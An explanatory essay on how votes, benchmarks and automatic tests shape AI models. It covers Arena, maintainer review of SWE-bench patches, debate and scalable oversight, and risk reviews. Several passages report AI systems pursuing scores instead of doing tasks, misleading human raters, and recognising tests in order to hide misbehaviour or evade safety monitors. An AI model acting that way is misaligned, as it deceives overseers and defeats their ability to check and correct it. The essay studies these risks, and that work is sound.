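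The Arena figure is less damning than the one for MT-Bench. If one combination accounts for 71% of the variation, a typical test of ability correlates with it at about 0.84, the square root of 0.71. Arena's correlation is well below that, at 0.62, so capability explained about 38% of the variation in Arena ranks, and style and charm could explain much of the rest. The 26 models also ranged from tiny to very large. Votes may follow ability much less closely among current leaders, whose Arena scores differ by only a few points.

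Votes worked fairly well in 2024 for choosing the more able of two very different models. That is some support for preference selection as a route to capable AI, but it is not evidence that the winning model has better goals.

Misaligned behaviour still falls as models become more capable. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published audit results for four Claude models from the same round of later training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reproduces them. On a scale where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and the most capable, Fable 5.2, at 2.67.

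Kaplan attributes the improvement to more intelligent models generalising better from their alignment training, in which case the improvement is real. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the audit. A correlation between safety and capability can't distinguish between these explanations. Claude Fable's modest place on Arena's Alignment Index also suggests that more capable models are not always safer.

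### Code that passes its tests

Benchmarks can also miss much of what people want from the task they are supposed to represent. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source software projects. Epoch AI explains that a model receives the code from before the fix and a description of the problem, then writes a patch. A computer then runs tests that should pass once the problem is fixed, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed.

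METR asked four programmers who maintain three of these projects whether they would accept such patches. They reviewed 296 patches by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 patches by people, without knowing which were which. The projects had already accepted all 47 human patches, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They rejected some because the code was messy or broke other code, and some because they didn't fix the original problem.

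On average, the models' adjusted success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when automatic tests did. METR doesn't regard this as a limit on what the models could do, because each had only one attempt and couldn't respond to criticism as a human programmer would. Newer models may also write better code. The result still matters for choosing between versions, because a developer who looks only at the tests can't tell which passing patches the maintainers would accept.

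If selecting models by benchmark makes the benchmark a less reliable measure of usefulness, scores should rise faster than usefulness itself. METR found a hint of this in models' success with the maintainers, which rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their success on the tests. But when METR counted only models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, far too small to distinguish from zero.

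Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but equally valid solution. This was uncommon in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at rejected patches for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem.

### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

AI companies also use famous unsolved problems in mathematics as a benchmark. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected in a declaration, which one of them posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

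The medallists write that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing the solution, simplifying it and eventually teaching it to students. AI companies can now produce solutions faster than anyone can do this work, and they often announce them before writing them up properly or crediting earlier research. This is a case of causal Goodhart. Solutions used to come with insight because a person needed the insight to find them, but a company that aims directly at solutions can produce them without the insight.

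In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested and can treat checked machine proofs the same way. That is reasonable for someone who only needs to use a result, but not for someone who hoped the proof would explain why it is true. M. Levent Doğan, of LMU, agrees with the medallists about understanding but blames mathematicians too, because universities have long judged researchers by counting papers. His complaint strengthens the medallists' diagnosis, since it means people were already optimising the proxy before AI companies arrived.

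Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Terence Tao, the best-known signatory, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months earlier. The medallists complain that large numbers of correct answers may not be what mathematics needs, rather than that the answers are wrong.

### Training on tests of correctness

Developers also train models with checkable rewards, which come from automatic tests of correctness instead of human opinion. A test might check whether a program runs properly or whether a proof is valid. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming problem and two pass every test. Each pass earns 1 and each failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.125. A common method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, giving the two successes +0.875 and the 14 failures −0.125. Training then makes the model more likely to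 write what the successful attempts contained.

A vote between two answers and a pass-or-fail test each carry at most one bit of information, but the test remains more reliable as models improve. A voter who can't follow an advanced program has to judge it by how it looks, whereas a computer can still run it. The test also has no learned reward model to exploit, and a cheerful explanation doesn't affect the result.

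Votes have an advantage over checkable rewards when a task is too hard for the model, because a person could still point out which of two failed attempts was closer. With a checkable reward, if all 16 attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. This happens about 98% of the time for a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries. Developers who rely on checkable rewards therefore need many problems that their models can solve sometimes but not always.

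Checkable tasks need tests without loopholes. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of automatically graded environments, and 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a mistake in even one reward can teach a model to pursue scores instead of doing the task properly. Kaplan writes that faulty environments caused some recent misbehaviour by AI systems. Removing people's opinions from the grading removes the incentive to please a human rater, but the model still has an incentive to score well with the automatic grader.

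The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows that advanced work can be checked without people voting on whether it is correct. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Few people could have compared two such proofs and picked the better one, but nobody needed to, because a small program checks every line by the same rules of logic.

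People still had to confirm that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier with a similar name. That takes expert judgement, but the experts only have to read a short statement instead of 17 million lines. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks.

The proof shows that a model can now do work that a vote could not have shown to be correct. It doesn't rule out that preference judgements helped produce Claude. Developers train chatbots on human or AI judgements as well as on tests, and a model that ignored instructions would have been little use to Alpöge, who guided the approach.

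### What has made models more capable

Kaplan's figures offer a way to separate two sources of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. He sets this against Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index works much like Arena's ratings, except that each model faces tests instead of other models:

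expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(ability − difficulty)))

where each benchmark has its own difficulty and its own s, which sets how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. *Epoch AI*, an online set of notes about the organisation that created the index, says that most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal, so outsiders can't fully check its scores.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
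|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but still scored below o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's models, with three successive Sonnet models having nearly the same loss but scoring 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning.

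Reinforcement learning can use votes as well as tests, so we can't tell from these numbers alone which mattered. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on people's preferences, so preferences were probably not what was new in o1. This is consistent with the Wall Street Journal's account of GPT-4o, in which early versions trained heavily on users' choices rose on Arena but hardly improved at science and reasoning. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its public index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when companies began to concentrate on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That timing is consistent with the new training methods having driven the gains, though other things changed in those years too.

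Better pretraining has also become important again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. People wrote much of that text, so their knowledge and values enter the model without anyone having to compare two of its answers.

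Kaplan attributes recent progress mostly to better algorithms, meaning methods that get more ability out of the same amount of computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. Kaplan writes that developers trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because engineers need it to test new ideas.

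Engineers commonly keep the ideas that lower the loss or raise test scores. This repeated selection between versions relies mostly on automatic measurements rather than human judgement. Müller and colleagues worry about this kind of breeding for ability. Preference judgements seem to have done more to make capable models usable than to make them capable.

### Does human judgement put a ceiling on AI?

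David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human judgement will hold AI back if developers continue to rely on it. They object to prejudgement, in which a person scores an action before seeing what it leads to. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its rater fails to appreciate. They want agents to learn from rewards "grounded" in the world, such as exam results, carbon dioxide measurements or profits.

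DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which Silver helped to create, illustrates the problem. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. A panel voting on moves would probably have rated it poorly, and training on those votes would have made such moves rarer. AlphaGo learned from who won, and the move helped it win. Silver and Sutton's own example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated around 100 million more by practising against a proof checker.

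The limit on preference selection is higher than it may seem, because people can recognise many things they can't produce. The proposal by Leike and colleagues rests on this assumption. In the backflip experiment, for example, people only had to recognise the better of two clips, and 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot to flip. The limit applies where people can't recognise a better answer when they see it, and that depends heavily on when they judge. The Go commentators, for example, could have judged AlphaGo's move well once the game was over.

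Grounded rewards also don't determine what is worth doing. No rule defines a good life or a worthwhile theorem the way the rules of Go define winning. A developer who waited two years to see how the restaurant investment turned out would still have to decide whether money was the right thing to measure.

Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this. In their proposal, a user who wants to get fitter might have an agent track heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback would adjust how these measurements combine into a reward. People would then judge the results of the agent's advice instead of the advice itself. This is a better use of preferences than voting on answers, because people have learned something by the time they respond. But like other delayed feedback, it can still reward users' attachment to the agent, as it probably would have with GPT-4o's most devoted users.

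Checkable rewards and preferences address different problems, so both are needed. A proof checker can verify that a proof is valid, but it can't determine which theorems matter. Votes can reflect what people care about, but they become unreliable for judging whether difficult work is correct.

### When the work is better than the judge

This unreliability is already visible in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, where people accepted more wrong answers after the model had been trained to win their approval. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI team trained a model to criticise other models' answers, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training examples that people had rated as flawless.

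Experts with plenty of time miss errors as well. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a landmark of 20th-century algebra, fills about 15,000 pages written by many mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in published arguments that specialists had relied on for decades, though most were minor and the theorem stood.

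More voters don't necessarily help. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of picking the better of two answers, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the answers are so hard to judge that the worse one looks slightly better, and each person has only a 45% chance of picking correctly, the majority will be right about 16% of the time. A large vote therefore amplifies a small average error. The calculation also assumes that people err independently, but voters who are all swayed by the same confident tone will tend to make the same mistakes.

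One remedy is to give people an AI assistant that points out problems. McAleese and colleagues tested such a critic model on code with naturally occurring mistakes, and reviewers preferred its comments to human-written ones 63% of the time. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

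In debate, a more ambitious remedy, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Proponents hope that lying is harder when an equally able opponent is looking for the lie. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose correctly between two possible answers 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

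These gains were large even though the researchers chose debaters for persuasiveness. Having an opponent evidently makes a difference, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that when a single AI model argues with someone, its false claims persuade about as well as its true ones. It also helped that a program checked whether each quotation in the debates appeared in the story.

Debate helps less when the judge lacks skill, not just information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, debate reliably beat having the judge answer alone. On tasks without a hidden text, including maths and coding, the results were mixed. These tasks are closer to the hard cases for advanced AI, where the judge can see everything and still not understand it.

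*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds as overseers fall further behind the systems they check. With an overseer 400 points weaker, on a scale like Arena's, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of debates but only 10.0% of games in which the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in code. The models tested are now well behind the frontier, so the percentages won't carry over exactly, but they suggest that the form of oversight matters as much as the strength of the overseer.

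By 2026 researchers were using AI judges on real work, as Transluce did with coding agents. This help lets people judge harder tasks than they could alone, but AI judges tend to favour their own responses. If the assistant, the judge and the model being judged were trained similarly, they may also miss the same mistakes.

### Models that recognise a test

Even if raters or automatic tests caught every bad answer they saw, developers would still see only how a model behaves during testing. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, could behave well when tested and differently otherwise.

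A model that recognises tests can hide its misbehaviour from developers. If a model misbehaves in 5% of suitable situations and never recognises a test, a developer who stages 200 such situations is almost certain to see at least one failure. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to about 63%. At 99% recognition it falls to about 10%, although the model is just as dangerous in real use.

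This concern has affected official assessments. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about the alignment tests, because it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened their results. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

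Real use is informative because a model has fewer cues that it is being graded. But good behavior in real use is reassuring only about situations that have already come up, and a model with bad aims may not have had a good chance to act on them in a few weeks of answering questions and fixing code.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Training can unintentionally make things worse. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

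In October, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

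The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The review concludes that good results on the available tests don't show whether the models have bad goals, given the training and selection that produced those results.

If AI systems are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, they will become less safe as they improve. 机器之心 reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 on Anthropic's index in June 2026 and that an unreleased model scored 186.3 in November. Kaplan proposes, among other measures, that developers test whether their models can evade safety monitors. Such a test measures what a model could hide, so a developer can act on the result without knowing the model's goals. It has the same weakness as the others, because a model that recognised the test could deliberately fail to evade the monitors.
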